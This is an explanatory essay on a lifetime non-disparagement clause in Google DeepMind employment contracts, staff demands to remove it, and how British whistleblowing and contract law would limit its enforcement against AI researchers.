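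Liguori has argued that the greatest danger may come when AI works exactly as designed, because people will have designed it for surveillance and war. That danger doesn't depend on AI escaping human control, though she did tell Bloomberg in April that the independence of AI agents worried her. Her complaint was about what companies and governments choose to do with AI. Better alignment research would not answer it, because people could still object to a commander's orders even if an AI system followed them perfectly.

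Liguori knew of her lifetime ban when she spoke to the BBC. She argued that talking about facts is not criticism, and said she thought it important for the public to know these things. But in the same interview she said that Google's push into military operations made her ashamed to work there, which is hard to call a neutral statement of fact.

She seems to have understood this. In an interview with Ette Media, recorded before the Post's story appeared, she spoke of "breaking the rules from the inside" and encouraged others to do so. She thought the legal risk was worth taking, and that people often imagine the limits on them to be tighter than they are. She is a strong witness that the clause exists, but less typical of the people it affects, since it works best on those who never speak to a reporter.

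In the same report, Google employees told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to talk about AI safety and military uses because of their contracts. Liguori described fear of retaliation and career damage, and a feeling of being watched. Two current DeepMind employees spoke anonymously. One expected that many who had joined for the lab's original mission might leave, and that people at the start of their careers would replace them. The other said some staff were fighting, while others had concluded that nobody could expect to change such a large company.

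The clause is hard to separate from everything else on that list. An employee who wants a promotion or a good reference has reason to keep quiet about her employer, whatever her contract says. The lifetime term matters most after she leaves, when Google can no longer demote or dismiss her.

### Google's first answer

A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company works with public-sector organisations worldwide and reviews such contracts through a consistent process, which includes checking compliance with its acceptable-use policies and AI principles. The spokesperson also said that Google has dedicated channels where employees can safely raise concerns, from business ethics to misconduct, and strict policies against any retaliation.

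The quoted reply does not address the clause. Google did not deny that it had barred Liguori for life from criticising it, explain why it would want such a term, or say whether it would act against her. The BBC's story was mainly about military contracts, which may explain why Google's reply was too. But the story also covered fear of speaking publicly, and Google responded to that by describing ways to speak privately.

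Those channels offer little to someone in Liguori's position. Google described them as being for employees, and she was leaving. She had already objected inside the company, as had Turner and the 600 signatories of the April letter, and Google had heard them and signed. A company is entitled to listen to its staff and disagree, but the remaining dispute is then between the company and the public, and staff can't take it to the public through an internal channel.

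The promise about retaliation also doesn't clearly cover lawsuits against former employees for breach of contract. Most people would take it to mean that Google won't dismiss or demote an employee for raising a concern. Google's lawyers might regard such a lawsuit as ordinary enforcement of an agreement, even if the former employee saw it as retaliation. Google did not say until November that it does not enforce the ban against people who have left.

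On 21 October, the day the BBC published its story, Kirsch congratulated Liguori on X and drew attention to the finding that contracts made staff afraid to speak, which Google had not addressed. He called the finding "very important". Ette Media cites press reports that other employees checked their own contracts after Liguori left and found similar lifetime clauses. Radar Digital reported that by early November they were pressing Google to change the old agreements.

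## The staff demand and Google's answer, November 2026

The Washington Post published its report on Tuesday 3 November, 13 days after the BBC published its interview with Liguori. Spider's Web explains that the ban on criticism in the British contract the Post read has no end date, so someone who signed it in 2023 at 28 could still be bound by it in the 2070s.

Two current DeepMind employees told the Post that terms like this make it harder to inform the public about what AI might do. "This technology is just really consequential and it's also changing really fast," one said, in a quote reprinted by International Business Times. According to a Brazilian account, Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026), one source said AI was not just another technology, because it could greatly affect humanity and democracy.

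An engineer's knowledge of a model is most useful to outsiders while people are still using that model, and AI companies replace their models quickly. Her opinion of it twenty years later would be mostly of historical interest. The ban on speaking during the job and in the first year or two afterwards therefore probably does more to keep useful warnings from the public than the missing end date, which made the headlines.

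Both employees asked the Post not to name them, which Spider's Web finds telling in a story about freedom to speak. They had good reason to be careful, because they were criticising Google while still working there and Google's promise about enforcement mentions only people who have left.

### The discussion inside DeepMind

Dozens of staff had recently discussed their contracts on an internal communication platform, according to Spider's Web's account of the Post's report. Some openly criticised the clause. Others posted emojis alluding to *1984*, George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state.

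Wilkins says workers had set up a discussion group to consider what the clause meant for them, while Spider's Web and Jornal 24 Horas mention only discussion on the platform. The difference matters because an organised group could choose representatives and negotiate with Google, which people in a chat thread can't easily do. The looser description seems safer, since two accounts support it and Wilkins may have paraphrased freely.

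The discussion shows that interest in the clause went well beyond the two people who spoke to the Post, but not that dozens of people want Google to delete it. Some participants may only have asked a question, and an emoji is weak evidence that someone wants the clause deleted. The episode also somewhat supports Google's claim that staff can speak freely inside the company, because employees mocked a term of their contracts on an internal platform and the accounts of the Post's report mention no punishment.

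Radar Digital and Jornal 24 Horas trace the discussion to Liguori's interview, while IBTimes UK traces it to two October resignations over military work, presumably hers and Andreas Kirsch's. Colleagues had to check their contracts, which suggests that some did not know or had forgotten what they had signed. According to Wilkins, many had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job.

### What staff asked for

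International Business Times and Radar Digital both report that staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts, but other accounts leave some doubt about how much of the clause staff want to remove.

Spider's Web and Jornal 24 Horas both report that current employees want the change Google made for new hires to cover earlier contracts too. That change removed only the part of the ban that applies after employment. If Google extended it to everyone, a researcher could criticise the company from the day she left, but not while she worked there. If Google deleted the whole clause, she could publish her criticism while still employed, though she might face other consequences at work.

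The employees' argument supports the larger demand. One of them told the Post that the public "wants to know and deserves to know" about harms, and someone who believes that would presumably want to speak before resigning. Still, the smaller demand would be easier to win, because Google has already accepted those terms for new staff and would have difficulty arguing that they are unworkable.

Staff also want legal certainty. According to Jornal 24 Horas, they fear that Google could sue them even though British law protects some whistleblowers, and they will not know what they may safely do until the company clarifies the terms. Radar Digital reports that they expect this fear to make people censor themselves, even about risks that matter to the public.

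Google could reduce the uncertainty without changing any contract by publishing examples of what it counts as criticism. It could say, for instance, whether an engineer may repeat a figure from one of its safety reports. This would help a cautious employee who wants to discuss published research, but not one who wants to call a release reckless, because the clause forbids that.

No formal petition is on the public record. The A.V. Club writes that researchers "have begun petitioning their bosses", but it probably used the verb loosely. The other accounts describe staff pressing the company or protesting, and none gives a text, a number of signatories or a deadline.

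The demand is harder to assess than the April letter against classified military work, which showed publicly how many people had signed and what they wanted. There is no signed public letter against the contract clause, so outsiders can't tell how many people support the demand or which version of it they support, and Google has no public document to accept or reject. But such a letter could itself breach the clause, so the lack of one is weak evidence of how many people object.

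### What Google said, and to whom

A Google executive answered staff, and a spokesperson answered the Post. Several accounts merge the two answers, which makes it hard to tell what Google has promised to whom.

Ette Media reports that the Post quoted the executive's assurance about former employees, so the newspaper must have got the words from a document or from someone who heard them. Neither Ette Media nor Radar Digital names the executive or says whether the assurance was spoken or written. The assurance protects only former employees but apparently wasn't addressed to them, so they would have learned of it from the press or from friends still at the company.

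Reports also differ on what Google said about enforcement. International Business Times says Google does not enforce the ban against former employees. The A.V. Club writes that Google told the Post it "doesn't plan to" enforce it, while Ette Media reports the executive as saying that Google would not do so. These could refer to past practice, present plans and a promise about the future, respectively. Unlike the differences between OpenAI's emails in 2024, however, these may come only from journalists paraphrasing the same sentence, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact wording of any one report.

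The early November accounts mention no legal action against Liguori, who had broken the ban in front of a BBC audience. That fits what the executive said, but it is weak evidence about the long term because less than three weeks had passed and a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to her criticism.

Google's spokesperson was more definite in telling the Post about a change to the terms for new hires. The change is presumably in writing, since it concerns employment contracts, but Google does not appear to have published the new wording. IBTimes UK's summary says that Google "will ease" the terms, suggesting the change was still to come, but Radar Digital, Spider's Web and International Business Times all report that Google had already made it. The timing would matter to someone who joined that autumn and might have signed either version.

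Jornal 24 Horas merges Google's two statements, reporting that Google said the clause in new contracts no longer applies to employees once they leave. Brazilian readers would learn about the better terms for new staff, but not that Google had also said something about the people who signed the old contracts, who may number in the dozens or the thousands.

The spokesperson also told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." It is unclear from this statement whether the dialogue can be public. The posts on the internal platform support the claim if it refers to discussion among colleagues, but a claim to encourage public criticism of Google would be hard to reconcile with a contract that forbids it.

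The clause allows general warnings about AI risk. According to Jornal 24 Horas, DeepMind's head warned in October of serious incidents involving AI agents. A junior researcher could probably say the same without breaching the clause.

The Post also observed that few people from Google had joined the calls to slow AI development, which came mainly from executives and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's non-disparagement clause might explain this, since both rivals began dropping theirs in 2024. But Google's staff may also be less worried, or may doubt that a slowdown would work, and comparing who has spoken out isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

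Google ended its answer by pointing to internal channels for reporting concerns, as it had in its October reply to the BBC. That reply had mentioned business ethics and misconduct, while the November answer described the channels as covering safety and responsibility in AI development. The new description is more relevant to researchers worried about a model, but the channels still give them no way to reach the public.

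### Who is still under the ban

Google's answer affects people differently depending on which contract they signed and whether they still work there. The table covers only the ban on criticism, which is separate from confidentiality duties. British whistleblowing law protects some disclosures for every group in the table.

| Contract and position | What the contract forbids | What Google has said about enforcement |
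|---|---|---|
| Existing contract, still employed | Criticising Google now and, on the terms the Post reviewed, at any time after leaving | Nothing that covers criticism during employment (inference) |
| Existing contract, departed | Criticising Google, with no end date | Google does not enforce the ban |
| New-hire contract, still employed | Criticising Google during employment (inference) | Nothing that covers criticism during employment (inference) |
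| New-hire contract, departed | No ban on criticism | No assurance needed |

New-hire contracts probably still ban disparagement during employment, because the post-employment part is all Google said it had removed. If Google had dropped the whole ban, its spokesperson would have had good reason to say so, since that would have been a much better answer to the newspaper's questions. The A.V. Club writes more broadly that Google has begun removing the agreement from new contracts, but the more detailed accounts are probably right. The published wording of a new contract would settle the question.

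An assurance that mentions former employees does not cover current staff. Google may in practice tolerate a good deal of criticism from them. It employed Liguori for months after she criticised its management to Bloomberg under her own name. But nothing in the accounts of the Post's report suggests that Google promised to tolerate such criticism from others.

Suppose four engineers each publish the article described earlier, which uses only public facts and calls a model release reckless. The two who still work at DeepMind both appear to be in breach, whichever contract they have, and Google could discipline them. The one who left on a new-hire contract is not in breach. The one who left on an existing contract has broken her agreement in the same way Liguori did, and she depends on Google continuing to follow its stated practice.

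The last two may have done the same work and left on the same day. The only relevant difference is when they joined, and the rule favours the newcomer. If anything, the public has more to learn from the longer-serving colleague, who can compare how the company tested its models in 2023 with how it tests them now.

Leaving can also take months. In Britain a departing employee may spend her notice period at home on full pay, an arrangement called garden leave, and she normally remains an employee until it ends. If the ban applies throughout employment, neither the new terms nor the assurance would help a researcher on six months' garden leave until that leave ended, and by then the model that worried her might have been in use for half a year.

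Google's assurance is also unclear about people who criticise the company while employed and then leave, as Liguori did. Read literally, it means Google does not enforce the clause against any former employee, so she should be safe from a claim over both what she told Bloomberg while employed and what she told the BBC after leaving. A company lawyer could argue that the assurance covers only criticism made after leaving. The difference matters to anyone thinking of speaking out in their last week at DeepMind.

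### The case for Google's answer

The assurance has an advantage over individual letters because it covers every former employee at once. Google doesn't have to track down people who left years ago, as OpenAI had to in 2024.

The Post's report also made Google's statement public. If the company later sued a former researcher over an opinion piece, journalists would quote the assurance, and other staff would stop trusting what executives told them. Google therefore has a strong practical reason to keep its word, even if lawyers disagree about how far the assurance is legally binding.

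The new terms are a more solid concession, because people who join on them can criticise Google after leaving without having to trust anyone. Eventually no one at DeepMind will have the lifetime ban in their contract. Changing the standard contract for new hires is an ordinary way for a company to start ending a practice quietly.

Keeping a ban during employment, if Google has done so, also has some merit. It protects trust within a team, and a researcher who finds it intolerable can resign and, under the new terms, criticise the company afterwards.

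That defence works for new hires but is weaker for existing staff, because the new terms release nobody who is already under the lifetime ban. Those people depend on the assurance, the part of the answer that Google can most easily change. Radar Digital notes that in 2025 the company removed commitments from its AI principles that had ruled out uses in weapons and surveillance. Staff who joined DeepMind partly because of such commitments therefore have reason to prefer a change to their contracts over an assurance.

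The reputational argument also has limits, since it works best for a famous critic with sympathetic coverage. An obscure former engineer in a dispute with the company might receive a private letter from a lawyer reminding her of the clause, which would do little harm to Google's reputation if no newspaper heard about it. Whether such a letter counts as enforcement is debatable, since nobody has gone to court. Google could close this gap by promising not to cite the clause at all, but the accounts of its answer do not mention such a promise.

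### The employees' reply

When asked about the suggestion that the clause might have no legal force, one of the anonymous employees said, "If it’s not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The A.V. Club and Wilkins both quote the remark.

The remark is about whether a court would uphold the clause, whereas Google's assurance is about whether the company would ask a court to do so. A company can choose not to enforce a valid clause or threaten people with an invalid one. Google has not conceded that the clause is unenforceable. According to accounts of its answer, it says only that it doesn't enforce the clause against former staff, so it may still believe it could.

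But the employee's reasoning can be applied to Google's actual position. If the company will never use the clause against people who have left, the post-employment part brings it no benefit in court. That part could then benefit Google only by discouraging people who read it from speaking out.

This argument is strong but a little too simple, because companies keep useless terms for mundane reasons. A lawyer may have copied the clause from an old template, and nobody may have wanted to amend a large number of signed contracts. Google might also be keeping the clause for an extreme case, such as a former employee who runs a long and dishonest campaign against the company, although English defamation law already offers a remedy for damaging falsehoods. Or its lawyers may worry that releasing British staff from the clause would encourage employees elsewhere to ask for the same. None of these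 reasons involves intimidation, but they are guesses, since Google hasn't publicly given any of them.

An engineer who finds a lifetime ban in her contract faces the same decision whether an executive put it there to frighten her or a clerk left it there by accident. She must decide how much to trust the assurance, and perhaps pay a solicitor to tell her what happens if she is wrong. Two anonymous interviews can't establish how many people keep silent as a result.

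Some of Liguori's colleagues seem to have learned of the clause only after her interview, so they couldn't have been afraid of it before then. The publicity may have had opposite effects on them, since it revealed both the restriction and that Google says it won't enforce it. Other employees already knew about the clause, including those who told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to speak. As far as is publicly known, they had no such assurance before the executive's statement, so it was probably a modest improvement for them.

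Wilkins's article raises doubts about whether Google would ever invoke the clause, but it omits the company's statement that it does not invoke it against former staff and the change for new hires. This makes the dispute look more one-sided than it was by 5 November. The employees' objection does not depend on leaving these facts out. Spider's Web reports both concessions and still concludes that an employer's assurance about a term is not the same as removing it from a signed contract.

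### What Google has not disclosed

Google has not disclosed how many people are under the lifetime ban. The number would help to show whether existing contracts are a minor administrative problem or a restriction on much of the laboratory. If only fifty people had signed, Google could release them all in an afternoon. Releasing several thousand would take longer, but could also have a much larger effect on public discussion. A count would need to include former employees, because the ban still applies after they leave.

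It is also unclear when Google introduced the new terms. If Liguori's ban came from the contract she signed on joining in 2023, Google was still using the old terms then. The Post's report shows that the new terms existed by 3 November 2026. Radar Digital's word "recently" suggests a date towards the end of that period, but there is no public evidence for a more exact one.

The date of the change would show what prompted it. If Google rewrote the contracts in the summer of 2026, for example, it had decided before Liguori's interview that it could do without a lifetime ban, and staff could fairly ask why it had not told them. If it rewrote them in the last two weeks of October, it was responding to public criticism, and more pressure might win further concessions. Google could have settled this by telling the Post which month it made the change.

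Google has also not explained why it left existing contracts unchanged. This omission is the hardest to defend, because an explanation would either strengthen Google's case or expose its weakness. If the obstacle is technical, such as a need for individual signatures, Google could say so and start collecting them. Employees would have little reason to refuse a change that only gave them more freedom. If Google still sees value in the old clause, it should be able to say what the clause protects that a new hire's contract does not.

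## What the remaining clause can forbid under the law

British law voids part of the clause, whatever Google decides to do about existing contracts. Wilkins reports doubts about whether Google could legally use the clause against staff, and links to the government's guidance on whistleblowing. Those doubts are justified for some statements, but whistleblowing law protects only disclosures of particular kinds of wrongdoing and danger, which leaves out a lot of ordinary criticism. No court has ruled on DeepMind's clause, so how the law applies to it is open to argument.

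### What counts as a protected disclosure

Parliament set out the rules in 1998, when it added Part IVA to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker has to make a "qualifying disclosure" and meet the conditions for the recipient she chooses. Those conditions are easy to meet when she reports to her employer and much stricter when she goes to a newspaper.

Section 43B defines a qualifying disclosure as a disclosure of information that, in the worker's reasonable belief, is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of these:

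1. a criminal offence
2. a failure to comply with a legal obligation
3. a miscarriage of justice
4. danger to the health or safety of any individual
5. damage to the environment
6. deliberate concealment of information about any of the above

The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds sexual harassment to the problems that whistleblowing law covers. The problem can be past, current or likely to happen, and a disclosure can still qualify for protection if the worker was wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable.

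Danger to health or safety matters most for AI, because an engineer with evidence that a model endangers people doesn't need to identify a law that Google has broken. The Right to Warn letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protection centres on illegal conduct, but that is less true in Britain than in much of the United States.

A researcher does need evidence about something fairly definite. Suppose she believes there is a 5% chance that some future system will kill everyone. She could argue that exposing people to a 5% risk of death endangers them, as most of us would say if crossing a bridge carried that risk. A company lawyer would probably reply that she is making a forecast about the whole industry and disclosing no information about anything Google has done.

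The Act applies wherever the problem occurs and whichever country's law governs it, so evidence that a foreign army was using Gemini unlawfully could qualify. Sofia Liguori and Alex Turner mostly objected to lawful military work, and such an objection would not qualify merely because many people share it. A disclosure also does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it, which is a serious obstacle for anyone with classified information.

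Section 43J makes any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer void "in so far as" it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. The section's heading mentions only confidentiality, but the rule covers "any provision", which is wide enough to include a ban on criticism. An engineer making a protected disclosure can therefore share an internal test result as well as criticise the company, whereas deleting the non-disparagement clause would only free her to criticise.

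The words "in so far as" limit the remedy, so the rest of the clause survives, including its application to criticism that isn't a protected disclosure. Parliament has passed a separate ban on clauses that silence complaints of harassment or discrimination, but it takes effect in September 2027 and does not apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*.

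Employers often write an exception for whistleblowing into clauses like this. The accounts of the Post's report don't mention one in DeepMind's contract. Leaving it out would not change anyone's rights, but an employee who read only her contract would misunderstand them.

### Staff who have left

The lifetime ban matters mainly to former employees, and the courts have had to decide whether the Act protects them. Diana Woodward worked for Abbey National's treasury arm until it made her redundant in 1994. She claimed that years later the bank refused her a reference and otherwise held back her career because she had raised concerns about how it handled investors' money. The bank denied wrongdoing.

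In *Woodward v Abbey National Plc* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that Woodward could bring a claim over retaliation after her job had ended. The Act's definition of a worker includes someone who used to work under a contract, and Lord Justice Ward thought it made "no sense at all to protect the current employee but not the former employee". But Woodward had raised her concerns while she still worked at Abbey National, and the judge expressly left open whether the Act would protect someone who first spoke out after leaving.

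A DeepMind engineer who resigns and then goes to a regulator makes the disclosure after employment has ended. The Employment Appeal Tribunal considered that situation in *Onyango v Adrian Berkeley T/A Berkeley Solicitors* (2013). Onyango left a law firm in June 2010 and reported it to a complaints body that September. He said the firm then accused him of forgery and dishonesty, which led to an investigation by the solicitors' regulator. The tribunal found nothing in the Act that limited protection to disclosures made during employment, and sent his case back for a hearing on the facts.

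Both cases concerned retaliation rather than whether a contract term was void. But section 43J uses the same definitions of a worker and a protected disclosure, so it very probably covers former staff too. A higher court could overrule the tribunal, but it would need a reason to read into the Act a time limit that Parliament didn't write.

### Evidence of danger, given to a regulator

Suppose a former DeepMind engineer has test results showing that a model in public use will give step-by-step instructions for making a lethal gas at home. She also has a message in which a manager tells his team to leave the results out of the published safety report. This information would almost certainly qualify, because it clearly shows both a danger and its concealment.

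Section 43F lets her take it to a "prescribed person", an official or body the government has named for the purpose. She doesn't have to tell Google first, but she must reasonably believe that the problem falls within that person's remit and that her information and allegations are substantially true. If she meets these conditions, neither the non-disparagement clause nor the confidentiality clause can stop her.

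Her difficulty is finding the right body. The government's list, *Whistleblowing*, had no heading for AI when officials updated it in November 2025. The list's update history shows that they added more bodies on 2 June 2026. One was the regulator of private security firms, which announced its new status in *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). No listed body appears to be responsible for AI safety as such, but anyone planning a report would need to check the current order.

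The AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but it is a research organisation inside a government department and does not appear to be a prescribed person. The Act has a separate route for reports to ministers, but only for workers whose employer is a government appointee or a body with government-appointed members, which rules out Google's staff. If the engineer took her evidence to the institute, a tribunal would probably have to apply the same tests as for a newspaper, though it would surely find the institute a more reasonable recipient.

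Some bodies with other responsibilities could take her report. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* names the Health and Safety Executive for risks to the public from people's activities at work, but only in the industries where it enforces health and safety law. Local councils enforce that law in most offices, and the order names them too. A London borough council may therefore be the proper recipient for evidence that a chatbot could help someone kill people. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers online services under the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner covers data protection.

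The engineer could also go to a member of parliament. The order prescribes MPs for every matter it assigns to anyone else, so she would not have to choose correctly between the council and the Health and Safety Executive. But an MP can't order Google to withdraw a model. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) says that whistleblowers need an agency with the power to act as much as they need protection.

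The European Union launched a whistleblower tool for its AI Act in November 2025, according to Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers*. A British engineer could presumably use it to submit evidence about a model on sale in Europe. But she would again face the stricter tests unless the British government has prescribed the body that receives the evidence.

She can see a solicitor before doing any of this. Section 43D protects a qualifying disclosure made while obtaining legal advice, with no further conditions, so the clause cannot stop her from showing a lawyer the evidence and asking what to do with it.

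### The same evidence, given to a newspaper

If the engineer takes the test results to a reporter, section 43G protects her only under certain conditions. She must again reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. She must not act for personal gain, so payment from the newspaper could put her protection at risk. Going to the press must also be reasonable in all the circumstances.

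She must also meet one of three conditions: she has already given Google or a prescribed person substantially the same information; she reasonably believes that Google would punish her for telling either; or there is no prescribed person for the problem, and she reasonably believes that Google would be likely to conceal or destroy the evidence if she told the company.

Google's internal channels can help an employee who later wants to speak publicly. If she reports a danger internally without result, she has met one of the Act's conditions for going to the press. A tribunal must also consider what the company did about her report and whether she followed its procedure. It would therefore help her to keep a copy of what she reported and when, if she can do so lawfully.

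Google's assurance could make another route slightly harder. A former employee who says she feared punishment would have to explain why, given that Google had said it did not enforce the clause against people like her. She could answer that a company can also punish someone with a bad reference or a claim for breach of confidence. But the assurance might still help Google's lawyers argue that she should have gone to the company first.

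To decide whether a disclosure was reasonable, the tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. The engineer would be in a much better position if she described the failed test to a specialist reporter than if she posted the recipe for the gas online.

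For an "exceptionally serious" failure, section 43H drops the requirement to fit one of those three situations. The engineer would still have to reasonably believe that her evidence was substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and choose a reasonable recipient. Evidence that a widely used model helps people make a lethal gas seems a good candidate. But the Act doesn't define "exceptionally serious", and the official guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* leaves tribunals and courts to decide case by case, so she would have to speak before she could find out whether they agreed.

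### The opinion that Google's governance is inadequate

If she discloses no test results and tells the newspaper only that Google's AI governance is inadequate, whistleblowing law may not protect her statement, because section 43B requires a disclosure of "information". Andreas Kirsch told the BBC much the same thing about Google's governance.

The leading case is *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Karen Kilraine, who managed an education project for a London council, had complained in a letter of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". The Court of Appeal held that this complaint, which did not say what anyone had done, was too vague to qualify, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2018).

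A statement can be both information and an allegation, so the court did not draw a strict line between them. The test, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal quoted in *Leclerc Amtac Certification Ltd* (2020), is whether the statement has "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of showing one of the problems on the statutory list. "Google's AI governance is inadequate" has almost no specific factual content. The engineer could improve it by saying that the committee responsible for approving a model met once, for twenty minutes, and never saw the failed safety test.

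Even that may not be enough, because poor governance is not on the list, and a company can run a bad committee without breaking the law or endangering anyone. She would need to connect the twenty-minute meeting to a danger, for example by saying what the test had found. That would make it a qualifying disclosure, but she would again have to meet the conditions for going to a newspaper, and she would probably be disclosing confidential information.

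So the Act may protect an engineer who leaks a secret document about a lethal risk, but not a colleague who voices mild criticism. This reflects Parliament's purpose, which was to get evidence of serious problems to people who could act on it, rather than to give employees a general right to criticise their employers. The non-disparagement clause covers criticism in general, so much of what it forbids remains forbidden.

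The same goes for an employee who calls a published testing period reckless or says Google should not sell AI to armies. If she can point to facts that tend to show a danger or a breach of law, she can argue that the law protects her. Otherwise she must rely on the assurance or on a court's reluctance to enforce the clause.

### What Google could ask a court for

If Google sued a former employee over an unprotected statement, it could ask for damages to compensate for its loss, but it would have to show that her words had cost it money. It would struggle to separate the effect of one engineer's article from everything else that customers read about the company. A court that found a breach but no loss would normally award only a token sum.

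The legal bill could hurt her more. The losing side in an English civil case usually pays much of the winner's costs, and even a defendant who expects to win has to pay her own lawyers while the case runs.

Google could also seek an injunction, an order forbidding her to publish or repeat the criticism. English courts will often enforce a promise not to do something, even without proof of loss. But section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it harder to stop publication before a trial, because the company would generally have to persuade the judge that it was likely to win a ban on publication at trial.

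The judge would have to consider the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the 1998 Act brought into British law. The law can still restrict speech to protect reputations or confidential information if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Google could argue that the engineer is an intelligent adult who accepted the clause along with a well-paid job. Courts take such agreements seriously because otherwise nobody could rely on a promise of silence, including an employee whose former employer has agreed not to talk about her.

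Her lawyers could reply that the ban has no end date, applies to true statements, and covers a subject the public has an obvious interest in hearing about from insiders. Many staff reportedly accepted it as a condition of getting the job. Google's change for new hires may be the most awkward fact for the company, because it suggests that the lifetime ban isn't necessary.

English courts refuse to enforce restrictions on a former employee's work that go further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests, so a lifetime noncompete clause for an ordinary researcher would have little chance of being enforced. It is uncertain whether a court would apply that doctrine to a ban on criticism, which doesn't stop anyone from earning a living. A judge weighing free expression might reach a similar result by asking what legitimate interest Google still had twenty years later.

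Google would probably have a hard time enforcing the ban against accurate, public-spirited criticism from someone who left long ago. It would have a better chance against a recent leaver who attacked former colleagues by name over a private quarrel. These are predictions, since nobody has brought such a case, and few engineers would want to be the first to test the clause in court.

Current employees face a more immediate risk, because Google can discipline or dismiss them without going to court. The Act lets them bring a claim if Google retaliates against them for a protected disclosure. If their criticism is unprotected, they could rely only on ordinary unfair dismissal law, and an employer's case is stronger when the contract forbids what the employee did.

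### Whether the assurance binds Google

A former employee might point out that Google said it does not enforce the clause. Radar Digital and other outlets report the assurance, but its legal force depends on its exact words, who heard it and what they did as a result.

If Google doesn't sue Liguori over her BBC interview, she might eventually be able to argue waiver, meaning that Google chose, by words or conduct, not to insist on its right. But overlooking one breach doesn't ordinarily waive the right to object to the next, and many contracts say so expressly. A company normally has six years to sue for breach of an ordinary English contract, so the time limit alone wouldn't protect her until October 2032.

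Promissory estoppel fits better. It can stop someone from going back on a promise not to enforce a legal right, even if the other person gave nothing in return. In the classic example, the *High Trees* case of 1947, a landlord had halved the rent on a block of London flats because the war had left many of them empty. The judge, Alfred Denning, said the landlord could charge the full rent again once the flats had filled up, but could not have claimed the other half for the war years.

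To use this defence, the engineer would need to show a clear promise that Google would not enforce the ban. She would also need to show that she relied on it, and that it would be unfair to let the company change its mind. Each point raises a difficulty:

- "We do not enforce this" can describe a practice without promising to continue it. "We will not enforce this" is much closer to a promise, and the press accounts disagree about which Google said.
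- Because the executive was apparently speaking to current staff, a former employee would have to argue that Google meant people like her to rely on the assurance, though the company's decision to answer the Post in public might help.
- She must have acted because of the assurance. Liguori spoke to the BBC before the executive's statement became public, so she would struggle to say that she relied on it then. An engineer who read the assurance in November and published an article in December would have a much better case.

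Even a successful defence might be temporary. As in *High Trees*, a party can often restore its original rights for the future by giving reasonable notice. Google could give notice next year that it will enforce the clause from then on. The engineer would probably still be protected for the article she had already published, but not for anything she published after the notice took effect.

Estoppel is also mainly a defence. It could help her if Google sued, but it would not normally let her sue Google for sending a threatening letter. She would have to pay lawyers before finding out whether the argument worked.

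With a signed release, a former employee wouldn't have to prove that she relied on anything or guess whether the policy will change. English law does not usually enforce a promise unless the recipient gives something in return, and a former employee typically gives the company nothing for a release. The standard solution is a deed, which is signed with extra formalities and is binding even if she gives nothing. It should come from the company named in her employment contract, which may be a British subsidiary rather than Google itself.

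The assurance still has some value, because a judge would be unlikely to look favorably on a company that told the public it didn't enforce a clause and then enforced it. But the engineer would have to argue about fairness and the wording of press reports, whereas with a deed she could produce a document signed by Google.

### American laws on AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of advanced AI models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks, and from retaliating against those who do. It covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, and applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with suitable authority inside the company, but not to newspapers.

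California sets a high threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The British Act requires only danger to "any individual". A model that helped one person poison his family would meet the British test but might well fall short of California's.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold for protection. It would cover employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also cover contractors. Congress had not passed these protections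 when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

Neither measure is likely to help London staff much. American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within its own jurisdiction unless its text indicates otherwise, and an engineer who lives and works in Britain under a British contract would have to overcome that presumption. She might have an argument if she had transferred from California or was reporting decisions made at headquarters. Otherwise, she might have to take evidence of a catastrophic risk to her MP first, whereas a colleague in San Francisco could take the same evidence to California's attorney general under a law written for AI developers.

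## Whether a clause that is not enforced still keeps people silent

Wilkins wrote, based on two anonymous interviews, that DeepMind's clause seemed to be working as intended by scaring staff who would like to keep the public informed. Economists have better evidence on how workers respond to contract terms that a court would reject or an employer never enforces. Most of it comes from studies of American noncompete clauses, and it supports the employees' claim that an unenforced clause can intimidate people. It also suggests that many workers ignore a clause until somebody reminds them of it.

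### How an unused clause can deter

In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) model the burden a worker expects from a noncompete as the product of three numbers: how likely she thinks her contract is to contain the clause, how likely she thinks the clause is to be used against her, and what she would lose if it were. Threatening to use the clause counts as using it. They suggest that the same reasoning may apply to confidentiality agreements. It also fits a ban on criticism.

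Suppose a former DeepMind engineer is 80% sure that she signed a non-disparagement clause. If she did, she thinks there is a 5% chance that Google would try to enforce it, and she expects a legal fight to cost her £100,000. Her expected cost of speaking out is £4,000 (0.8 × 0.05 × £100,000). If she finds the clause in her contract, the expected cost rises to £5,000. If she then reads Google's assurance and lowers her estimate of the chance of enforcement to 1%, it falls to £1,000.

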